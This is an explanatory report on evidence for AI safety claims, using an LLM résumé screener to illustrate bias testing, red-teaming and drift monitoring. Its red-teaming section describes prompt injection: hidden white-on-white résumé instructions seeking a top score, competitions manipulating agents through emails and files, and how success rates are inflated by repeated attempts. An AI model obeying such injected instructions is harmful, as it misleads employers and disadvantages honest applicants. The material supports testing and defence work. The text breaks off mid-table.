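# Bias testing, red-teaming and drift monitoring as evidence of AI safety: what each measures and what auditors accept

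## The three activities and what it means to offer them as evidence

AI assurance gives people who did not build an AI system good reason to be confident in a stated claim about it. The term comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides the work into measuring how a system behaves, evaluating its risks and effects, and communicating the findings to those who need them. Organisations that deploy AI systems get most of their evidence from three activities. Bias testing compares how a system treats different groups of people. In red-teaming, testers attack a system to find out how it fails. Drift monitoring checks whether a system changes after release. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted over 524 companies in the UK assurance market, which added about £1.01 billion to the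 economy in 2024.

Suppose an employer receives several thousand job applications a year and buys a résumé-screening system to sort them. The vendor built the system on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes text in reply to a prompt. The vendor rents access to this model from the company that developed it. For each applicant, the vendor's software puts the résumé and the job description into a prompt, and the model returns a score from 0 to 100 with a short written reason. The employer sets a cut-off score. Applicants who score at or above it advance to a recruiter, and the others receive a rejection.

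### What each activity asks

A bias test measures whether a system's outcomes or errors differ between groups. Testers collect cases for which they know or can estimate a characteristic such as sex or ethnicity, then compare the system's results across groups. For the résumé screener, they would compare the share of women who advance with the share of men. The vendor can run the test before release on old or invented résumés, and the employer can repeat it later on real decisions. The test alone doesn't show that a difference is unfair. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, define fairness as avoiding "unjustified" differences in outcomes, so someone still has to judge whether a measured difference is justified.

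Red-teaming tests whether a person who is trying to make the system fail can do so. Testers begin with a threat model, which Owotogbe and colleagues define as the assumptions about what an attacker can know and do. A realistic attacker of the résumé screener is an applicant who controls every word of one résumé but cannot see the vendor's prompt. The applicant might add an instruction to give the top score, in white type on a white page so that a recruiter won't see it. Red teams do most of this work before release or before a large update, though they can also attack a live system. They report the failures they found, and often the share of attacks that succeeded. These shares are hard to compare across systems. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on attack success rates, running the same procedure on two systems is neither necessary nor sufficient for a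 valid measurement.

Drift monitoring starts once the system is in use. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) phrase the central question as "Does the system continue to work as intended?" They say tests before release cannot answer it because those tests mostly take place in controlled settings that leave out the variety of real use, and because an AI system may respond differently to the same input on different occasions. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as a statistical problem in which the monitor compares a stream of measurements with a baseline and tries to detect a shift quickly without raising too many false alarms. Both fairness and accuracy can shift after release, so a monitor may track the same quantities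 a bias test measured earlier.

In practice, the monitor often has no reliable standard to compare against. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops described missing performance baselines and a lack of reliable correct answers. The lack of correct answers is acute in hiring, because the employer never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

### From "safe" to a claim that someone can check

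Engineers who assure aircraft, railways and other hazardous systems have long organised their evidence around claims, and international standards bodies have agreed on terms for doing so. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025) defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim holds or will hold. A claim is a true-or-false statement that specifies a property of the system, limits on that property's value, the conditions and period for which those limits apply, and how much uncertainty is tolerable. Evidence is the data cited in an argument for the claim, such as test results, inspections or audits, and the argument explains why those data bear on the claim. To use a spreadsheet of selection rates as evidence, someone must therefore state the claim it is meant to support and explain why it supports that claim.

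The further a claim goes beyond what a test measured, the more evidence it needs. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This result is reasonable evidence that the system can also answer textbook linear algebra questions, since the two kinds of problem share techniques. It is weak evidence that the system reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert, which involves abilities that the competition hardly tests. The paper also argues that imperfect tests can be useful, because a result that fails to support a broad claim may still support a narrower one.

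*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) discusses a system that detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina with high accuracy, measured against ophthalmologists' gradings. This result supports the claim that the system can detect the disease in such photographs. Claiming that it can guide referrals or treatment in a particular clinic requires further evidence from that clinic.

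"The résumé screener is safe" is too vague to be true or false. It becomes checkable when the employer adds four details:

- **A system version:** version 2.1 of the vendor's product, with a named model, prompt and cut-off.
- **A use:** choosing whom to interview for warehouse supervisor jobs.
- **A population:** everyone who applied for those jobs between March and August.
- **A threshold:** the share of women who advance is at least four-fifths of the share of men, a figure borrowed from a US rule of thumb.

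Anyone who has the decision records and knows the applicants' sex can now check whether this claim is true. Each detail also prevents one way of overstating the evidence. If the claim doesn't name a version, the vendor can replace the model and keep citing the old test. If it doesn't name a use, someone may cite a result for warehouse supervisors to support using the model to hire engineers. If it doesn't name a population, a test on invented résumés can be presented as evidence about real applicants. If it doesn't set a threshold, the employer can describe almost any gap as small.

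Other formulations have similar requirements. Owotogbe and colleagues want an assessment of robustness (a system's ability to keep behaving acceptably when conditions change) to specify the object, behaviour, acceptance criterion and conditions. *A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* offers a template in which testers measure the amount of a concept in a population of instances. In the hiring case, the concept is unequal treatment, the instances are screening decisions, and the amount is the ratio between two selection rates. Neither formulation specifies where the employer should put the threshold. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) lists a further problem among its open questions, which is how a pass mark should allow for chance when a system answers the same prompt differently on different days.

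### The model, the system and the organisations behind them

The first detail, the system version, covers more than the model. The model is the component that learned from data. The system the employer uses also includes the vendor's prompt, the software that extracts text from a résumé, the cut-off, and the screen on which a recruiter reads the result. If the employer raises the cut-off from 70 to 80, different people advance even though the model has not changed. Test results for the model alone therefore cannot settle a claim about who gets an interview. Owotogbe and colleagues note more generally that failures can come from interactions among components, which leaves auditors unsure whether testing the model is enough.

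Several organisations build or use these components, and the law assigns them different duties. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the definitions in the EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. In the hiring example, the model's developer is the provider of the model, the vendor is the provider of the screening system, and the employer is the deployer. An employer that built its own screener on a rented model and put it into service under its own name would be both provider and deployer.

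The evidence is scattered in the same way. The model's developer can test the model thoroughly but has probably never seen the vendor's prompt. The vendor knows the prompt but not the employer's applicants. The employer has the applicants and their outcomes but usually knows the least about the model. A claim about the whole arrangement needs evidence from all three, and perhaps none of them can collect it all alone.

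### Who does the checking, and what the result is called

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international vocabulary for testing and certification, classifies checks by the checker's relation to the object being checked. In a first-party check, the checker is the organisation that provides the object or is the object. In a second-party check, the checker has an interest in using the object, as a purchaser does. In a third-party check, the checker is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the object. The vendor's test of its own screener is a first-party check, and the employer's test of the screener before buying it is a second-party check.

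A check by an outside consultant is still first-party if the consultant acts on the vendor's behalf and under its control. The label also depends on the claim. If the claim concerns the employer's own hiring process rather than the vendor's product, the same test by the same staff becomes a first-party check.

ISO/IEC defines an audit as a process of gathering information about an object and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the object meets requirements specified beforehand. An audit goes beyond testing because the auditor has to judge whether the observations a test yields under particular conditions are adequate for the claim. How much evidence suffices, and how independent the auditor must be, depends on the law or scheme governing the audit. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) suggests that "evaluation" or "assurance" may be a more apt term than "audit" when a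 product team examines its own system.

An attestation is a statement, issued after a review and a decision, that the object has met the specified requirements. It is not in itself a legal guarantee. ISO/IEC call a first party's attestation a declaration. Certification is attestation by a third party, so a vendor cannot certify its own product in this sense.

Conformity assessment is the broadest of these terms and covers any demonstration that an object meets specified requirements, including testing, inspection and certification. The EU AI Act uses it only for the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements.

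People use all these words more loosely in policy debates. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* groups assessing, evaluating, auditing and verifying under one heading, and describes current proposals ranging from independent audits of particular uses to a government body that would approve AI systems before release. A reader who sees "independently audited" in a vendor's brochure has to ask which of these took place.

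### The employer's three claims

The employer in the example will want to tell its applicants, its lawyers and perhaps a regulator that the screener does not disadvantage any group, that nobody can manipulate it into harmful output, and that it still works as it did when the employer approved it. These claims correspond to bias testing, red-teaming and drift monitoring, respectively. The employer must narrow each claim before any evidence can support it.

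The version of the first claim above covers only women and men. "Any group" would also include older applicants, disabled applicants, members of ethnic minorities, and people who belong to several of these groups. The employer may have no data on some of them, and without data it cannot calculate a selection rate.

Because the second claim uses the word "nobody", it covers every attack that anyone might devise, but a red team can try only some of them. A checkable claim would be that, in version 2.1, none of 200 listed attacks succeeds within ten attempts by a tester who controls only the résumé. The claim would also have to define harm. One example could be an unqualified applicant getting a high score through hidden text. A written reason that insults an applicant, or repeats details from another person's résumé, is a different kind of failure and requires different attacks.

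For the third claim, the employer needs a record of how the system behaved on the day of approval. It could keep a fixed set of 500 résumés and the system's original decisions on them, and claim that the current system makes the same decision to advance or reject on at least 95% of them. This claim covers only whether the decisions have changed, so a screener that treated women badly at approval and treats them just as badly a year later would pass.

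The employer may also not know that anything has changed. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) recounts how, in March 2023, developers renting access to OpenAI's GPT-4 reported that it had begun to follow instructions differently and write code in a different style, although OpenAI had announced no update. No automated alert fired, and the change came to light about a week after it began, through posts on a developer forum. Monitoring that counts errors would miss such a change; detecting it requires comparing outputs with earlier ones. *Test Before You Deploy* points out that companies hosting language models rarely disclose version identifiers or detailed update notices. An employer that writes "version 2.1" into a claim may therefore be unable to establish which model was running on the day of the test.

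## Bias testing: what is computed and what it shows

A bias test of the résumé screener calculates the selection rate for each group of applicants and a figure that compares those rates. More elaborate tests also compare the screener's mistakes across groups. The tester first chooses which groups to compare, which outcome to count and what data to use, and changing any of these choices can turn a pass into a fail.

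### Groups, outcome and data

Much of bias testing practice comes from US employment law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces many workplace civil rights laws, has had guidelines on selection procedures since 1978. Under the EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on those guidelines, employers compare men with women, and compare each racial or ethnic group with the one that has the highest selection rate. Employers include a group if it makes up at least 2% of the local labour force or more than 2% of the applicants. The guidelines do not cover duties under the federal age discrimination law, so an employer that wants to make a claim about older applicants has to design its own comparison.

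The employer could measure the outcome by counting who advances to a recruiter, who gets an interview or who gets the job. Under the guidelines, the agencies usually examine a single step only when the whole selection process shows a disparity. But if the screener rejects too many women and recruiters then favour the women who remain, the hiring totals may show no disparity, so a claim about the screener should be based on the screener's own decisions.

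Records of real decisions describe the actual applicants, but some applicants never state their sex or ethnicity. Before release, testers have only old or invented résumés, which may differ from the ones that arrive later.

### The impact ratio

The basic calculation takes two divisions:

- selection rate = applicants in the group who advance ÷ all applicants in the group
- impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

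Suppose 400 men and 400 women apply, and the screener advances 200 of the men and 168 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 42%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.42 ÷ 0.50 = 0.84. The screener passes the four-fifths rule, under which the EEOC (2024) generally regards a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially different selection rate that disadvantages a group.

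The EEOC describes the four-fifths rule as a basis for an initial inference and for requiring more information, so passing or failing it does not settle whether an employer has discriminated. An employer whose process has an adverse impact must show that the process is valid, for example that its scores predict job performance, or justify it in another way the law allows.

The ratio also depends on whether the tester counts acceptances or rejections. In an example from the *Questions & Answers*, a rule against hiring people with an arrest record disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of non-Hispanic white applicants. The pass rates are therefore 90% and 96%, and their ratio of 0.94 is well above the four-fifths threshold, yet Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected. The agencies would treat the arrest-record rule as having an adverse impact. The problem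 is worst when nearly everyone passes, because even a large relative difference in rejection rates then has little effect on the ratio of pass rates.

The rule's official status may soon change. *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements* (July 2026), by the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, describes the EEOC's plan to rescind the guidelines and notes that they stay in effect until the agency completes the process. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Rescinding the guidelines would not remove liability for disparate impact, which Congress wrote into the statute.

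### Why the ratio and the significance test disagree

A tester can also ask how easily chance could have produced the gap. The usual method for two selection rates is a z-test, which divides the gap by the amount that such gaps typically vary when both groups have the same underlying rate:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. By convention, a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time.

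For the 800 applicants, p is 368 ÷ 800 = 0.46, the denominator is about 0.035, and z is 0.08 ÷ 0.035, or about 2.3. The gap is significant even though the screener passes the four-fifths rule. If 20 men and 20 women apply for another post, and 10 men and 7 women advance, the ratio drops to 0.70. That clearly fails the rule, but z is only about 1.0, so the gap is not significant.

| | Large pool | Small pool |
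|---|---|---|
| Men who advance | 200 of 400 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Women who advance | 168 of 400 (42%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.84 (passes) | 0.70 (fails) |
| z | 2.3 (significant) | 1.0 (not significant) |
| Approximate 95% interval for the ratio | 0.72 to 0.98 | 0.33 to 1.47 |

The two criteria disagree because the impact ratio measures only the size of the gap, while the z-value also depends on the number of applicants. A modest gap can therefore be significant in a large pool, and a wide one can be insignificant in a small pool. With selection rates of 50% and 35%, the gap would become significant at about 84 applicants per group. In the pool of 40, giving one man's place to a woman would change the counts to 9 and 8 and the ratio to 0.89, which would change the verdict under the impact ratio.

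According to the EEOC, a gap that passes the four-fifths rule may still be adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a gap that fails the rule may not be adverse impact if the numbers are small. When the numbers are small, the agencies may look at a longer period or at results from the same procedure elsewhere. The EEOC chose the ratio as the main criterion because a significance test often misses a large real difference when an employer makes few selections.

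Women advanced at 84% of the men's rate among these 800 people, but that figure is an estimate of the ratio for next year's applicants. The interval in the table includes long-run ratios as low as 0.72, so an employer that wants to claim the screener will stay above 0.80 needs more data or a higher ratio.

### Errors and calibration

Selection rates leave out whether the right people advanced. To include that, the tester needs to know which applicants were qualified, which the employer never learns for those it rejects. One workaround is to have experienced recruiters grade a random sample of résumés with the names removed. "Qualified" then means "qualified in the recruiters' opinion", and any prejudice in their grading carries over into the test. With those labels, the tester can compute two error rates for each group:

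- false positive rate = unqualified applicants who advance ÷ all unqualified applicants
- false negative rate = qualified applicants whom the screener rejects ÷ all qualified applicants

The gap in each is one group's rate minus the other's. Calibration concerns the scores themselves. A score is calibrated by group if, among applicants who receive a score of 80, about 80% are qualified in every group, and likewise for every other score. (A language model's score out of 100 has no such meaning until someone checks it.)

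A screener generally cannot have all of these properties, though each sounds like something a fair screener should have. For example, a screener might give only two scores, 80 and 20, and advance everyone who gets 80. Each group has 100 applicants, and the scores are calibrated in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score 80, advance | 50, of whom 40 qualified | 20, of whom 16 qualified |
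| Score 20, rejected | 50, of whom 10 qualified | 80, of whom 16 qualified |
| Base rate (share qualified) | 50% | 32% |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| False negative rate | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

A score of 80 means the same thing in both groups, but the screener rejects half of the qualified applicants in group B and only a fifth of those in group A. This happens without anyone treating the groups differently. A smaller share of group B's applicants are qualified, so a larger share fall into the low band, and the screener rejects everyone in that band, including those who are qualified.

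*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves that this conflict is not specific to these numbers. The theorem combines calibration with two further conditions, that qualified people have the same average score in every group and that unqualified people have the same average score in every group. Scores run from 0 to 1, x is the average score of unqualified people, y is the average score of qualified people, and p is a group's base rate. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so (1 − p)x + py = p. For group A this gives x + y = 1, and for group B it gives 0.68x + 0.32y = 0.32. The only solution to both equations is x = 0 and y = 1, which means perfect prediction. If base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, at least one of the three conditions must fail.

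The result explains a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) recounts that the news organisation ProPublica called the tool unfair because its false positive and false negative rates were unequal, and that the tool's makers answered that it was calibrated. Both sides could be right about the numbers. The paper argues that equal error rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair procedure, which should instead give proper weight to the interests of each person who faces the risk of a wrong decision.

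*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) avoids the conflict by requiring the score to be calibrated and the decisions based on it to have equal error rates. The paper applies this to COMPAS and removes the imbalance in errors while keeping the scores calibrated. In the example above, an employer could equalize the error rates by advancing a random 68% of group A's high scorers, along with all of group B's high scorers and a random 8% of its low scorers. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of about 14% and a false negative rate of about 46%. However, far more of group A's qualified applicants would be rejected, and two applicants with the same score could have different chances of advancing because of their group.

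The tester therefore has to choose a measure, and the choice depends on whose interests the claim is meant to protect. A recruiter who reads the scores needs them to be calibrated. A qualified applicant in group B has more reason to care about the 50% false negative rate. Someone applying the four-fifths rule would compare the selection rates of 20% and 50%, a ratio of 0.40. A fairness claim that does not name its measure is close to meaningless, since a vendor could truthfully advertise this screener as "calibrated across groups" despite that ratio.

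### Swapping the names

A tester can send a language model two résumés that differ only in a name or some other marker of group. For example, the tester makes two copies of each résumé in a set, one with a typically male name and one with a typically female name, runs both through the whole system, and compares the decisions within each pair. Social scientists have long used this design to test human employers, and call it a correspondence study.

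Comparing the same résumé under a man's name and a woman's name makes the test sensitive. Suppose that of 500 résumés, 220 advance under either name, 30 advance only with the man's name and 12 only with the woman's. The selection rates are 50% and 46.4%, and the impact ratio is 0.93. An ordinary z-test that ignored the pairing would give a z of about 1.1, which is weak evidence of a difference. But the 458 pairs with identical decisions carry no information about the effect of the name. Among the other 42, a split of 30 to 12 gives a z of about 2.8, which is strong evidence that the name matters. The model may also score the same résumé differently on different runs, so the tester should run each version several times to measure how often the decision changes when the name stays the same.

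*BiasLab* (2026) cites one such test, a study of résumé screening by Wilson and Caliskan, in which models favoured White-associated names in 85% of cases and never favoured Black male names over White male ones. The 85% measures how often a preference appeared, not how large it was, so converting it into an impact ratio for a particular employer would require that employer's cut-off and applicants.

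*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) has ChatGPT act as a hiring manager and tests two prompt changes meant to reduce bias. An employer that adopts such a change needs to repeat its bias tests. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compares several language models with a specialised hiring model on both accuracy and bias. Reporting both is sensible because a screener that advanced people at random would do very well if judged on bias alone.

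A name swap isolates the effect of the name, so its main limit is that it misses bias from other parts of the résumé. A screener that marks down career breaks will reject more women, but it will still pass the test because it marks down both copies of a résumé equally. Names also suggest age and social class, so a difference in results between two names may not come from sex or ethnicity. The employer needs selection rates from real applicants to catch the first problem and many names per group to reduce the second.

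Testing one employer's screener also doesn't show what happens when many employers rent similar models. *Monocultural Biases* (2026), an experiment with prompts built from sampled career profiles and signals of race and gender, reports that correlated biases across models lead to unequal rates of systemic exclusion. For example, if five employers' screeners each rejected 50% of men and 58% of women, and decided independently, all five would reject about 3% of men and 7% of women. If they all ran the same model and it always reached the same decision about each applicant, the figures would be 50% and 58%. Each employer's impact ratio would be 0.84 in both cases.

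### Question benchmarks

Model developers more often report results on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. The best known for bias is the Bias Benchmark for QA, or BBQ. Each question mentions people from different groups. In some versions the text does not contain enough information to answer, and a model that names someone anyway may be relying on a stereotype. In others the text supplies the answer, and the benchmark tests whether the model follows a stereotype instead. Scores run from −1 to 1, and zero is the least biased. Anthropic and Google both used BBQ to test models released in 2023.

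The employer needs to know whether a good score predicts fair screening. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) studied this question more generally, using links between gender and occupation. They gave seven models short artificial tasks adapted from existing benchmarks, such as working out which person a pronoun refers to. They then had the same models write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary software users, and exercises for English learners, with 30 or 64 texts for each of 40 occupations. They applied the same three bias measures to both kinds of task.

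Of the three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, the middle one looked least biased on all the artificial tasks. On the realistic writing tasks, it was least biased in two of the nine combinations of measure and task, while picking a size at random would be right in three on average. Results also barely matched across the writing tasks, so a test on bedtime stories would not have predicted bias in the language exercises. The models are old and the study covers a single type of bias, but it is one of the few that directly compare benchmark scores with realistic output.

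A newer study, *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026), questions whether the scores are stable enough to predict anything. The researchers ran 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on BBQ and on Difference-Awareness, a benchmark that tests whether a model recognises when it should treat groups differently. They kept the questions the same and changed only how the answer options were presented, in eleven ways, and whether the model gave its answer before or after its reasons. They ran each of the 22 combinations five times.

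For the typical model and category, layout accounted for 55% and 61% of the variation in the two BBQ scores, and for 90% and 85% in the two Difference-Awareness scores. Only the layout and random variation between runs could differ within each calculation, so a high share means that layout mattered more than chance, but the shift in the score may still be small. With 22 layouts and five runs each, layout would appear to explain about 19% of the variation even if it had no effect. The most quoted comparison is a 57-fold difference between one model's scores for physical appearance. Those scores were 0.122 and −0.002, and the ratio is large mainly because the second is close to zero.

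The effect on rankings is harder to dismiss, because in the categories that Tang and colleagues plot, models routinely moved through the full range of positions as the layout changed. If a vendor chose its model because it ranked first on a bias benchmark, that ranking may have been due to the format of the answer options.

Tang and colleagues propose observing how a model behaves in conversation instead. They had two copies of the same model discuss a question, assigned one copy an identity, such as an older or a Black person, and measured how often it gave way when the two disagreed. Across 8 million transcripts from eight open models, some patterns recurred on three benchmarks. For example, several models held their positions more firmly when assigned a Black or older identity. This consistency is an advantage over the question scores, although all the conversations used one fixed layout.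 Tang and colleagues do not compare the patterns with hiring or any other real decisions, so an employer could not use them to support a claim about its screener.

Even scores with the same name may not be comparable. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that studies using BBQ calculate the bias score in different ways. At best, benchmark scores give the employer a reason to look more closely at a model before renting it. A swap test on the finished screener, with its real prompt and cut-off, is much more direct evidence about the claim the employer wants to make.

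### Testing until something passes

Someone who controls the data can often find a version of the test that the screener passes. *Auditing the Audits*, a study by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues of the bias audits that New York City requires of some employers, warns of "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors give a misleading picture by selecting data or models with better figures.

An employer can easily get a passing figure for a screener that fails the four-fifths test in the long run by testing it repeatedly and reporting the best result. Suppose the screener's long-run selection rates are 50% for men and 35% for women, and the employer tests it each month on 20 men and 20 women. By chance, the women's rate will be at least four-fifths of the men's in about 37% of months. An employer that tests for four months and reports the best one has an 84% chance of reporting a pass. A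 vendor can likewise try several candidate models, cut-offs or ways of grouping jobs and report the best result.

The remedy is to choose the version, population, period and measure before looking at any results, and then to report every test. The published ratio alone doesn't show whether the employer did this. Larger samples also help, because their results vary less by chance, which leaves less room to pick a favourable one.

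### Groups within groups

A screener can pass bias tests for sex and for race and still fail one for Black women. For example, the 800 applicants could be split into four groups of 200 by sex and race (Black or white), with 100 white men, 100 Black men, 96 white women and 72 Black women advancing. The impact ratio is still 0.84 for women, and it is 43% ÷ 49%, or 0.88, for Black applicants. But only 36% of Black women advance, compared with 50% of men of either race, for a ratio of 0.72. The gap between Black women and white men is statistically significant.

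The EEOC does not require employers to make such comparisons, because it considers a neutral and objective procedure that has no adverse impact on any race or sex unlikely to have one on a subgroup. The example shows that exceptions can occur, and the agency accepts that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup may suggest discrimination.

Groups defined by several characteristics can also be too small to test reliably. If the employer divided its 800 applicants by two sexes, five ethnic groups and three age bands, the average group would hold about 27 people, hardly more than in the small pool where a ratio of 0.70 was not significant. Combining several years of records helps if the screener has stayed the same. Name swaps help more, since a tester can create as many résumés for Black women as it needs, but they detect only a reaction to the markers on the page. Benchmarks currently add little.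 *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* describes the parts of BBQ that combine characteristics as comparatively understudied.

### The wrong target

Every measure so far depends on the assumption that the screener is designed to predict the right thing. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes the best-known case of a system that was not. US health systems used a commercial algorithm to select patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future health-care costs as a stand-in for medical need. Less money had historically gone to Black patients than to equally sick white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. In 2019 researchers reported in *Science* that replacing cost with a closer measure of need would raise the share of Black patients among those selected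 for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A test that checked the predictions only against actual costs might have found nothing wrong, because the algorithm was built to predict cost. The fault shows up when the tester compares the health of patients with equal scores. A bias test can therefore expose a wrong target if the tester collects data on a second outcome, such as health, and has some reason to doubt the first. Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to supply that reason by recording who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered, and why the stand-in represents the underlying goal.

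The résumé screener could have the same fault. If the vendor tuned it to predict which applicants recruiters had advanced in the past, it might faithfully reproduce their judgement, including their prejudices, and comparing its scores with more of their decisions would only confirm the match. The employer would need evidence of how well the scores predict job performance. But the EEOC's guidelines require evidence of validity only when an employer's selection process shows an adverse impact, so an employer might never have to validate a screener that has the wrong target but a good impact ratio.

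## Red-teaming: what a finding proves and what a success rate measures

A red team may report the failures it found, the share of its attempts that succeeded, or both. A failure shows that the system can go wrong in a particular way. The success rate is an estimate of how easily the system goes wrong, though many published rates are poor estimates.

### From scope to retest

A red-teaming exercise begins with a threat model and a scope, which lists the harms testers should try to cause. For the résumé screener, both can come from the first section. The testers control one résumé and try to win an undeserved high score, provoke an insulting written reason or expose another applicant's details.

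Some threat models give testers more information than a real attacker would have. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a public competition in which 464 people tried to manipulate AI agents through the emails, files and web pages that the agents read. An applicant who manipulates the screener through a résumé does much the same thing. The competitors could see the whole preceding conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the competitors' success rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, although more skilled testers might still exceed them.

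The organisers then choose testers or automated tools and give them instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 190 of them automated. The human testers ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals, and they had between thirty minutes and two weeks. Instructions varied in length from a single line to several hundred words.

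A judge decides which of the testers' attempts succeeded. The judge can be a person, a fixed rule or another language model. A rule can check whether an unqualified applicant scored above the cut-off, but deciding whether a written reason is insulting takes judgement. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition in which participants made about 1.8 million attempts, so automated systems judged them first and human experts heard appeals.

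Next, the team rates how severe each failure is. For the employer, a leaked home address is probably worse than a score that is ten points too high, but each counts as one success in a success rate. Feffer and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own rates.

Finally, the developer fixes what it can and the team tests again. *IH-Challenge* (2026) reports this process for a small OpenAI model, which was tested by 127 remote workers who could refine their attacks as they went. Their success rate was 36.2% against the original model and 11.7% after further training to make it more resistant. It fell to 7.1% when the developers added a program that checked the model's output. The workers could look for new attacks at each stage. If they had only replayed the old ones, a good result might have meant only that the model had learned to resist those.

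Replaying an old attack is still the obvious way to check a fix, but one replay isn't enough. Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks often failed when rerun on the same model. If an attack worked half the time before the fix and the fix did nothing, the attack has a 50% chance of failing one retest but only about a 3% chance of failing five in a row.

### What one failure proves

Suppose a tester gets a score of 95 for an unqualified applicant, then gets 95 again with the same résumé. This disproves the claim that nobody can manipulate the screener, however many other attempts failed. The tester doesn't need a representative sample, and the vendor has a specific fault to repair.

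The same failure is much weaker evidence of how often the system fails. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives formulas for weighing such results. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a system produces harmful output on 1% or 0.5% of a certain kind of prompt. By Kaur's formulas, a run of 520 prompts with no failures favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. A run with one failure still favours the lower rate by about 7 to 1, because a system with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times on average. One failure can therefore prove that a harmful output is possible and also be evidence that it is fairly rare.

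### Two conditions for comparing rates

An attack success rate is the share of attack goals that the judge counts as achieved within a stated number of attempts. If testers have 40 goals and achieve 10, the rate is 25%. People use these rates to claim that one system is safer than another, that a fix worked, or that one attack method is stronger than another.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* gives two conditions that together justify comparing success rates. It treats a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the attacker's goals and resources and on what counts as success. The first condition, conceptual coherence, is that comparing the underlying probabilities makes sense. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures its underlying probability.

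The paper explains the first condition with a medical trial. If researchers compared three-year survival on the standard treatment with two-year survival on a new one, nobody would accept the result as evidence that the new treatment was better. Adding more patients wouldn't help, because the two figures measure different things.

Even within one exercise, the success rate depends on what the testers count. Participants in Dziemian and colleagues' competition made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judging, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. The most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, failed on 0.5% of attempts, but it failed at least once on 13 of the 37 harmful behaviours (35%) that participants tried to cause.

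### One attempt or 392

*Comparison requires valid measurement* re-examines a study that compared two attack methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, an older Meta model. The study reported that the newer method achieved 89% of its goals and the established one 31%. For each goal, however, the study collected 392 responses with the newer method, eight from each of 49 settings of the model, and one response with the established method. A scoring program picked the most promising of the 392, and the study counted the goal as achieved if that response succeeded.

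If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in N attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.01 and N = 392, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. A method that works once in a hundred attempts would look almost perfect if testers reported it this way. The newer method may still be better, but the two rates can't establish that. A fairer test would give the established method 392 attempts as well.

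The researchers also tested repetition without any attack method. They sent Llama 2 7B Chat 160 supposedly harmful requests, unaltered, from an earlier study of 17 attack methods and sampled 50 responses to each. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one response as a success. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on that model with about 50 attempts, and most had scored below 60%. The two studies' judges were not identical, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. The earlier study's baseline used only one response per request and scored 31%, which made the methods look far more effective than they were.

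The formula applies to a single goal. Across many goals, two systems can have the same average attack success rate per attempt but different success rates after repeated attempts.

| | Every goal has a 1% chance per attempt | 1 goal in 100 always succeeds, the rest never do |
|---|---|---|
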